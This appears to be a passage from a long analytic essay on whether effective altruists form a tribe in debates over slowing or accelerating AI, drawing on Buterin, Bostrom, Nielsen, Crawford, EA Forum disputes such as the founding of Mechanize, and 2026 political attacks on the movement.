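If Buterin were convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that let it keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so a government could not quietly exempt its own military. This is a conditional position, as defined earlier, because Buterin would support this kind of pause only if the danger from AI were great and close, whereas he wants defensive technology to go faster whatever the danger.

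### Superintelligence as a protective technology

Differential technological development does not obviously mean slowing AI. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies that seemed especially worth promoting. He was more worried about nanotechnology at the time. He tentatively ranked sudden disasters by how likely they were to cause extinction, putting the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down.

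Nick Bostrom argued that humanity would eventually have to face the dangers of superintelligence, and that developing it before nanotechnology would make nanotechnology safer. A superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanobots and adequate defences. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

Some invented numbers show how much this depends on the risk from AI. Suppose nanotechnology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives before superintelligence, but only a 2% chance if a superintelligence is already there to help. Let *s* be the risk from superintelligence if people hurry, and suppose that waiting would allow enough safety work to cut it to a quarter of that. Hurrying gives the better chance of surviving both technologies when

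(1 − *s*) × 0.98 > (1 − *s*/4) × 0.90,

which is true when *s* is below about 11%. At 5%, humanity has a 93% chance of surviving if it hurries and 89% if it waits. At 20%, the chances are 78% and 86%, so waiting is better. Two people could apply Bostrom's principle correctly and reach opposite conclusions about AI because one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%. As with the break-even calculation for a pause, it also matters how much of the risk a delay would remove. If it removed none, hurrying would be better at any value of *s* short of certain doom.

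Superintelligence might not help, since Nielsen points out that it would make nanotechnology more dangerous if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people would now classify work on superintelligence as differential technological development, and wonders whether opinions follow whichever danger people are discussing most. In 2002 more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI, and by 2024 more worried about AI. Yet he finds it at least plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to develop adequate protection. Crawford used Bostrom's old ranking as an example of how hard it is to predict the future in the detail that matters.

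### Can anyone sort technologies in advance?

People often shorten the principle to "build defensive technologies, not offensive ones". When Nielsen tried examples on well-informed people, they often called a case obvious but disagreed about the answer. One of his examples is "Star Wars", the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s. Many analysts thought the shield, though it sounds purely defensive, would make an American first strike more likely and might provoke the Soviet Union into doing something rash. Each superpower refrained from attacking partly because it expected the other to strike back, and a shield would have made the United States less vulnerable to Soviet retaliation.

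Brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine, divide people in a similar way. Buterin favours them because he fears that humans will otherwise end up as the pets of superintelligent AIs, even friendly ones. By joining their minds more closely to computers, humans might keep some control over the future. Nielsen notes that the same devices could let companies or governments influence, or even dominate, the people who wear them. The risk would depend largely on who owned the technology, how secure it was and whether open-source versions existed. Buterin recognises the danger, so he wants a security-minded open-source movement to take the lead. This suggests that how people develop a technology can matter as much as which technology they choose.

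Far-UVC light, a form of ultraviolet light that could kill germs in the air of occupied rooms, is an easier case. Collier says effective altruists like it as a defence against future pandemics, especially engineered ones, while the progress movement likes it because ordinary respiratory diseases make people less productive. Crawford hopes it could basically eliminate respiratory disease, and Buterin's essay lists it among the projects of Balvi, a fund that supports work against airborne diseases. People can support it without agreeing on how likely an engineered plague is, because reducing colds would be worthwhile anyway.

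Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, has no such agreement behind it. Crawford lists it among the technologies that excite the progress movement. According to Nielsen, Bostrom warned in a 2019 paper against developing forms of it that would let individuals drastically change the climate on their own, and the climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that it might disrupt the Indian monsoon.

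Nielsen concludes that people can often judge the safety of existing technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials, but that differential technological development is meant to guide investment in new ones, whose long-run effects are much harder to foresee. Funders already use the idea, and if they misclassify a technology, they may create more danger than they remove. He does not reject the principle, but wants independent people with different views to review these judgements regularly.

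Buterin had already replied to this kind of doubt. He says that people argue about whether high taxes reduce or increase freedom without concluding that freedom is a useless idea, and that ambiguity at the edges of a principle is a reason to understand it better. This is a fair defence of the principle as a whole, but it helps less with AI, which is not a marginal case in this argument.

### Steering and stopping

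Crawford accepts that society can and should steer technology, but he complains that he hears far more support for the idea in the abstract than analysis of what to do in particular fields. Without that analysis, he says, a wish to steer turns quickly into general calls to slow, pause or halt a whole field, and he thinks this has happened with AI.

Collier replied that the idea is at least as much about what to build as about holding back. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on preventing engineered pandemics, does very little work on regulation. His projects include germ-killing light, security for DNA synthesis machines and monitoring wastewater for viruses. In AI, Collier pointed to better safety tests and methods for getting useful work out of systems that might be dangerous. Crawford welcomed this work. He compared METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to Underwriters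 Laboratories, whose engineers spent years devising tests and standards for electrical parts and building materials and helped make fires much rarer.

The reply shows that many effective altruists do more than ask others to stop, but not that building will be enough. Bostrom's definition also included slowing dangerous technologies. The explainer for Convergence Analysis argues tentatively for advancing safety rather than restricting technology where possible, because people resist restrictions on funding and knowledge, and these have a patchy record. Buterin preferred building too, but came to think it might not be enough if strong AI arrived within a few years. Crawford's worry that people forget the details does not apply to someone who moves from steering to a pause for that reason. It applies better to people who call for a pause without explaining what protective work needs the extra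 time.

Nielsen and others argue that some research on AI alignment and safety has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. If they are right, an effective altruist who funds only safety research may be speeding up the technology they fear.

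## Whether effective altruists behave like a tribe on AI

Effective altruists who rejected the word "decel" said they liked technology and would change their minds about AI if the danger turned out to be small. Their arguments with accelerationists and with one another give some evidence about both claims.

### Techno-optimists at heart

In Collier and Crawford's exchange, Collier granted that effective altruists worry a lot, but said that many of them are "temporarily embarrassed techno-optimists", because some of the best safeguards they have in mind are new technology. The phrase plays on an old joke that poor Americans think of themselves as temporarily embarrassed millionaires.

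Crawford replied that effective altruists should pay attention to what happens to their proposals in politics. Otherwise they could become "neo-Luddites" in effect, whatever they felt. Collier partly agreed, citing the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s. People had good reason to fear nuclear weapons and fallout, but the fear spread to nuclear power, which the United States then overregulated. Collier called this a terrible mistake and could easily imagine people who warn about AI making a similar one, because they cannot control how strongly others react.

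So a person can love technology and still act as the label describes. But Crawford's warning counts against effective altruists only if the rules they inspire slow AI more than the danger justifies, and judging that requires estimating the danger.

Collier also denied that effective altruists have a single policy on AI, and described them as fractious, with major factual disagreements. Crawford suspected that temperament, rather than facts, divided them from the progress movement. He said effective altruists think first about what could go wrong with a new technology, while his own movement thinks about what could go right, and he doubted that argument could do much to change this. If he is right, some people may reason sincerely from a p(doom) that depends a good deal on their temperament.

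Crawford did not support e/acc either. In *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*, an essay for The Roots of Progress, he wrote that he loved e/acc's vibe but found little in it beyond "memes and vibes". He thought builders needed serious answers about risk, and that safety was part of progress. He also found the effective altruists' talk of extinction exhausting, and blamed their ideas for the fight over OpenAI's board. When readers told him he had misread that episode, he added a note saying this was quite possible.

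### Arguments over names

After Altman's return to OpenAI, an EA Forum user posted the news under a headline saying that EAs were "out" of the board. Another user called this tribal, since nobody yet knew what had happened. Defenders said the headline was true, because Toner and McCauley had both lost their seats. Someone suggested naming the two instead. It was also unclear who counted as an effective altruist, because Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary who joined the new board, had said he agreed with some EA arguments. The poster changed the headline, which some readers disliked. One user who was disappointed by the outcome consoled the others that "we at least were the good guys".

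A similar argument took place on LessWrong when Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is small, wrote of belonging to an "Optimist community". A commenter asked Belrose not to create a tribal division where none had existed. Another user agreed that optimism shouldn't become a tribal identity but accused the commenter of "playing dumb", arguing that effective altruists were already pessimists and that the new name was a reaction to them. The commenter replied with some effective altruists' estimates. The safety researcher Rohin Shah had given a 90% chance that AI would be safe without extra intervention. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, put the total risk at 10% to 20%, and the blogger Scott Alexander put it at about 33%. All three took the problem seriously, but none thought catastrophe was the most likely outcome.

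When someone asked the EA Forum for serious critiques of e/acc, one user advised people to ignore the movement because its arguments were unusually bad and it had little power. This user still wanted effective altruists to engage with other accelerationists. Another user pointed out that the chief executive of Notion, a software company, and the president of Y Combinator, a startup investor, had both adopted the e/acc label. The second user seems to have had the better judgement, given how much influence accelerationists later gained in Washington.

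Some of the critiques were insults that had nothing to do with the probability of a catastrophe. One user called the philosophy "weak and cowardly and definitely not masculine", saying its followers surrender to whatever the universe wants. Another agreed and accused them of a "fetishistic submission to AI".

### A conditional position in tribal language

A 2024 post on the EA Forum contains both careful argument and open hostility. Its writer describes e/acc as an alliance of people who are "very naïve" and people who are "basically evil". The writer claims that the second group would not mind if an AI decided to kill everyone, and refuses to argue with them.

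The writer takes accelerationists seriously and tries to strengthen their case. They can ask for specific evidence that AI is an exception to technology's good record. But nobody can have direct evidence about a machine that does not exist yet, so only abstract arguments remain, and accelerationists can dismiss those as science fiction. The writer finds the accelerationist case tempting, but thinks other parts of history are less encouraging. Societies with better technology have often enslaved or colonised those without it, and humans keep less intelligent animals in factory farms. Most possible states of the world would also be fatal to us, so the more power an AI has to change the world, the more precisely its makers have to aim it.

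The writer then explains what would change their mind. They expected AI to match humans at all mental tasks in about 15 years, and would want to speed it up if another danger were as grave, would arrive as soon, and could be prevented by a friendly superintelligence. They considered several candidates:

- Nanotechnology probably won't arrive in time unless AI helps to develop it.
- Climate change is unlikely to cause anything as bad as extinction within 50 years.
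- Nuclear weapons could kill everyone tomorrow, but humanity has already survived them for much longer than 15 years.
- Engineered pathogens are the only danger that comes close, but advances in AI could also make them easier to design.

The writer invites accelerationists to make the case about pathogens, and says that even a partly successful argument could persuade the writer that AI should be slowed a bit less. To use invented figures, suppose that hurrying would bring superintelligence forward by five years and add five percentage points to the risk from AI, and that a safe superintelligence would end the danger from pathogens. Hurrying would improve humanity's chances only if pathogens had more than about a 1% chance per year of killing everyone. The writer's view would also change if superintelligence were forecast to arrive much later, because other dangers would have more time to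 cause a catastrophe first.

This position is conditional and unusually precise. But the writer also speaks as a member of a group that feels wronged, complaining that e/acc took its name "to mock people like me". The writer compares learning about AI risk to receiving a cancer diagnosis, and says they used to drink because of it and now protest. Near the end, they defend e/acc against people who call it a cult or fundamentally evil, and say they don't want to silence it.

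The writer's way of sorting opponents has some logic, since people who have the facts wrong might respond to evidence, while people who would welcome humanity's replacement might not. However, Barnett, who thinks the risk of extinction is low and does not much mind whether humans or AIs inherit the distant future, does not clearly fit either category. Calling people evil also gives readers a reason to stop listening to them, even on questions of fact. Still, the hostile language does not show that the writer's position depends on loyalty, since the writer says exactly which evidence would change it.

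### The dispute over Mechanize

Effective altruists faced this kind of disagreement among themselves in April 2025, when Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and founded Mechanize. The startup makes training environments and tests for AI systems and aims to automate the whole economy.

Barnett wrote on the EA Forum that they still considered themselves an effective altruist because they believed in using evidence to do good and in not discriminating against foreigners or other species. But Barnett thought slowing AI had become a "sacred" value that united much of the community more strongly than those principles did, even though it rested on uncertain factual assumptions. As evidence, Barnett said a prominent member had called them a "sellout and traitor" on X for co-founding an AI company. Other users identified the accuser as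 Holly Elmore, who campaigns for an AI pause.

The first reply called the accusation unreasonable, saying that reasonable people would disagree about AI and that Barnett could still be an effective altruist if Barnett sincerely believed Mechanize would do good. Some denied that Elmore spoke for the movement, while others pointed to Elmore's years of work in it. Another user wrote that Barnett could hardly be a traitor after arguing publicly against slowing AI for two and a half years. One reader found Barnett's defence unpersuasive but urged people not to vote the comment below zero, because it deserved a hearing.

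Others thought Barnett had gone beyond what Barnett called a "measured, academic disagreement". One told Barnett, "You're doing things in the space," and said a community can protect a philosopher's right to argue for something while still objecting when someone acts on it. That is reasonable, and it fits the idea that positions follow from risk estimates, because a person who thinks AI might kill everyone should object to a company that speeds up its development, whoever founded it.

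One critic complained that Barnett had taken funding from people who wanted to slow AI and had then used the results to speed it up. After another user objected, the critic corrected the claim, saying the funders had wanted to understand AI trends to make AI safer. Barnett replied that Mechanize had separate funding and would make no meaningful use of the earlier work. Another critic still thought the founders had damaged trust, because funders might now hesitate to support forecasting groups that employ people with a range of views. Someone could make this objection without treating slowing AI as sacred, but one user suspected that people were mainly reacting to which side the founders had joined.

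Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch AI, said he had started the organisation to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He also supported faster development so that people could benefit sooner, and wrote that he "selfishly" cared about his family and friends. Although he did not think the world actually faced this choice, he would not accept a 100-year delay even if it cut the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because almost everyone he knew would be dead by then. A 15% risk is high enough to make many effective altruists want AI slowed, but Sevilla refused because of whom he cared about.

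Some users called this a departure from the movement's impartiality. Others replied that effective altruists had always been allowed to love their families, and one said that nobody would have attacked Sevilla for it if he had been more worried about AI. If so, some critics held him to a stricter standard because of his conclusion about AI. That would be better evidence of tribal behaviour than the disagreement is.

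Another user said that either there was less of an "EA Orthodoxy" on AI than people thought, or those who disagreed with it were no longer effective altruists. If the people who disagreed had left, the movement's opinions would look more uniform even if nobody in it had changed their mind out of loyalty.

People also leave because they think effective altruists are too friendly to AI companies. In a farewell post on the Forum, one writer said it had been foolish to try to influence people on the industry's payroll, and gave up on the Forum's readers. One reader objected to being dismissed with everyone else. That reader had donated $30,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, partly because of the writer's earlier posts.

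### Do views on AI come in bundles?

One way to look for tribes is to see which opinions people hold together. An analyst on the EA Forum started from about 50 hand-picked Twitter accounts and used data on whom they followed to find other influential people. The analyst left out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, then collected about 400,000 tweets from roughly 740 accounts. An AI model summarised each person's views, and the analyst used the summaries to sort the accounts into five groups:

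| Group | What its members tend to think |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic safety establishment | AI could be catastrophic, but good institutions and engineering can make it safe |
| High p(doom)ers | Superintelligence will kill everyone by default, so the world needs a moratorium |
| Frontier capability maximizers | Developers should build bigger systems quickly and solve safety problems as they go |
| Open source democratizers | The worst outcome is a few companies controlling AI, so developers should share their models |
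| Paradigm skeptics | Current methods won't produce human-level AI, and its present harms matter more |

The last group is especially hard to classify as accelerationist or decelerationist. Its members think AI is too limited to take over, so their p(doom) is low, but many of them want tighter rules for companies because of bias or the treatment of workers.

The method may have made the groups look more uniform than they are. People who follow one another are more likely to share opinions, and an AI model summarising hundreds of tweets may leave out a person's doubts and contradictions. Errors in a companion study are another reason for caution. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to compare posts on Bluesky, where users lean left, with posts on Truth Social, where they lean right. GPT-5 sometimes missed sarcasm and cited posts as support for the opposite of what they meant. The write-up also reported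 that 64% of the claims from Bluesky were "very negative" about AI, but a reader noticed that the graph labelled this figure "somewhat negative". One of the researchers replied that the work was exploratory and fairly low-effort.

In 2025 Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said the AI safety community had split in a different way, into people who want to race to superintelligence "safely" and people who do not want to race at all. The first camp thinks someone will build it anyway, because of capitalism or China for instance, so it wants its own company or country to build it first. Both camps had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But when Tegmark asked the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign a 2025 statement against superintelligence, none did. An employee of one of these companies told him that fear for their career had kept them from signing.

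These camps do not correspond neatly to high and low estimates of the danger. Someone with a high p(doom) may still join the first camp because they think a pause is impossible. The employee's reason had nothing to do with any forecast.

A Forum user who shared Tegmark's post concluded that most effective altruists belonged to the first camp, and said this was why they no longer identified with the movement. Another user replied with a poll of 39 Forum users, in which 13% wanted nobody ever to build human-level AI, 26% wanted some kind of immediate pause, and 21% wanted a pause triggered by a particular event or threshold. Another 31% wanted other regulation, and 5%, or two people, wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American lab. The first user answered that what mattered was the movement's money and power, and that investments in Anthropic had corrupted both. The poll could not test that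 claim, because it included no large donors or representatives of the movement's main organisations.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines another supposed pair of camps, those who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about a future loss of control. It warns of "ideological sorting", in which people come to hold opinions in mutually exclusive bundles. Stereotypes spread more easily when few people hold views from both bundles. Groups understand each other better when they have "surprising validators", people who agree with the other side on some point or criticise their own. Crawford did this when he criticised e/acc, and so did the Forum users who defended Barnett while disagreeing with him about AI.

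Bristow and colleagues think the two camps' basic disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control. They also find differences in values that do not depend on this probability. One camp tends to add up benefits across everyone, including future generations, while the other gives priority to people who are already disadvantaged.

People may hold the same bundle of views on AI out of loyalty, or because they have read the same arguments, just as doctors agree closely about smoking because they have read the same research. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to compare effective altruists with outsiders who make the same risk estimates. Suppose that 80 of 100 effective altruists want a pause, but only 20 of 100 outsiders do. If those 100 supporters are exactly the people who put the risk above 5%, knowing whether someone is an effective altruist does not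 help predict their position once their estimate is known. But if 90% of effective altruists who put the risk at 10% want a pause, and only 40% of outsiders with the same estimate do, something besides the estimate is affecting their views. It could be loyalty, different values, or different expectations of how much a pause would help, so the researcher would need to ask about values and expectations too.

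Even a perfect match between people's risk estimates and their positions wouldn't rule out tribal influence, because people can pick up a p(doom) from their friends. To test for this, researchers could show everyone the same proposal or evidence, but tell half of them that it came from effective altruists and the other half that it came from e/acc. If people's support or estimates changed with the name, loyalty would be influencing them. Researchers could also ask people to write down in advance what evidence would change their minds, then check whether it did when it arrived. Sevilla's growing scepticism is a small example of someone moving away from the opinion of those around him.

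### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Bristow and colleagues wrote in 2024 that party politics had not entirely taken over the divide they studied. Two years later, the US government made effective altruism a political enemy. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X in September 2026, after several AI leaders called for slower development. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation, and Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, also describes officials casting effective altruists as the enemy. Accelerationists had called effective altruists "decels" in 2023 to discredit them, and officials were now using the movement's name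 to discredit other people who wanted AI slowed.

Effective altruism was easy for Republicans to attack. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left and nearly as many were men. People so alike may share opinions on AI for reasons that have little to do with AI. But concern about AI extends far beyond effective altruists. Forlini also cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

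Effective altruists answered much as they had in 2023. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety, because global health had received much more of its money for many years. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) also quotes Shanil Wijesinghe, who attended the movement's New York conference in October and called effective altruism "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". Another attendee, the genetics researcher Nadav Brandes, had at first found the focus on AI off-putting but now thought he had been "totally wrong". His example shows that members can change their minds, but he moved towards the group's opinion, so either loyalty or good evidence could explain the change.

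Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, says that critics judge the movement by its loudest minority, and that many members, even in AI safety, do not think AI will kill us all. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose argument about rescuing a drowning child helped inspire the movement, wrote that he was not "an AI doomer" and believed AI could go well. But Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, also contrasts the movement's popularity with Trump's poor approval ratings and attacks the administration's cuts to foreign aid. These points may be fair politically, but they aren't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

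NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a debate with many factions, and some critics of effective altruism think the movement is too accommodating of AI. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to stop them, and too willing to let AI inherit the future. Effective altruists do have ties to these companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to Scribner, and Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. People whose first loyalty was to slowing AI would probably have done neither, but effective altruists with jobs, friends or savings in AI companies have another loyalty that could affect their estimates of the risk.
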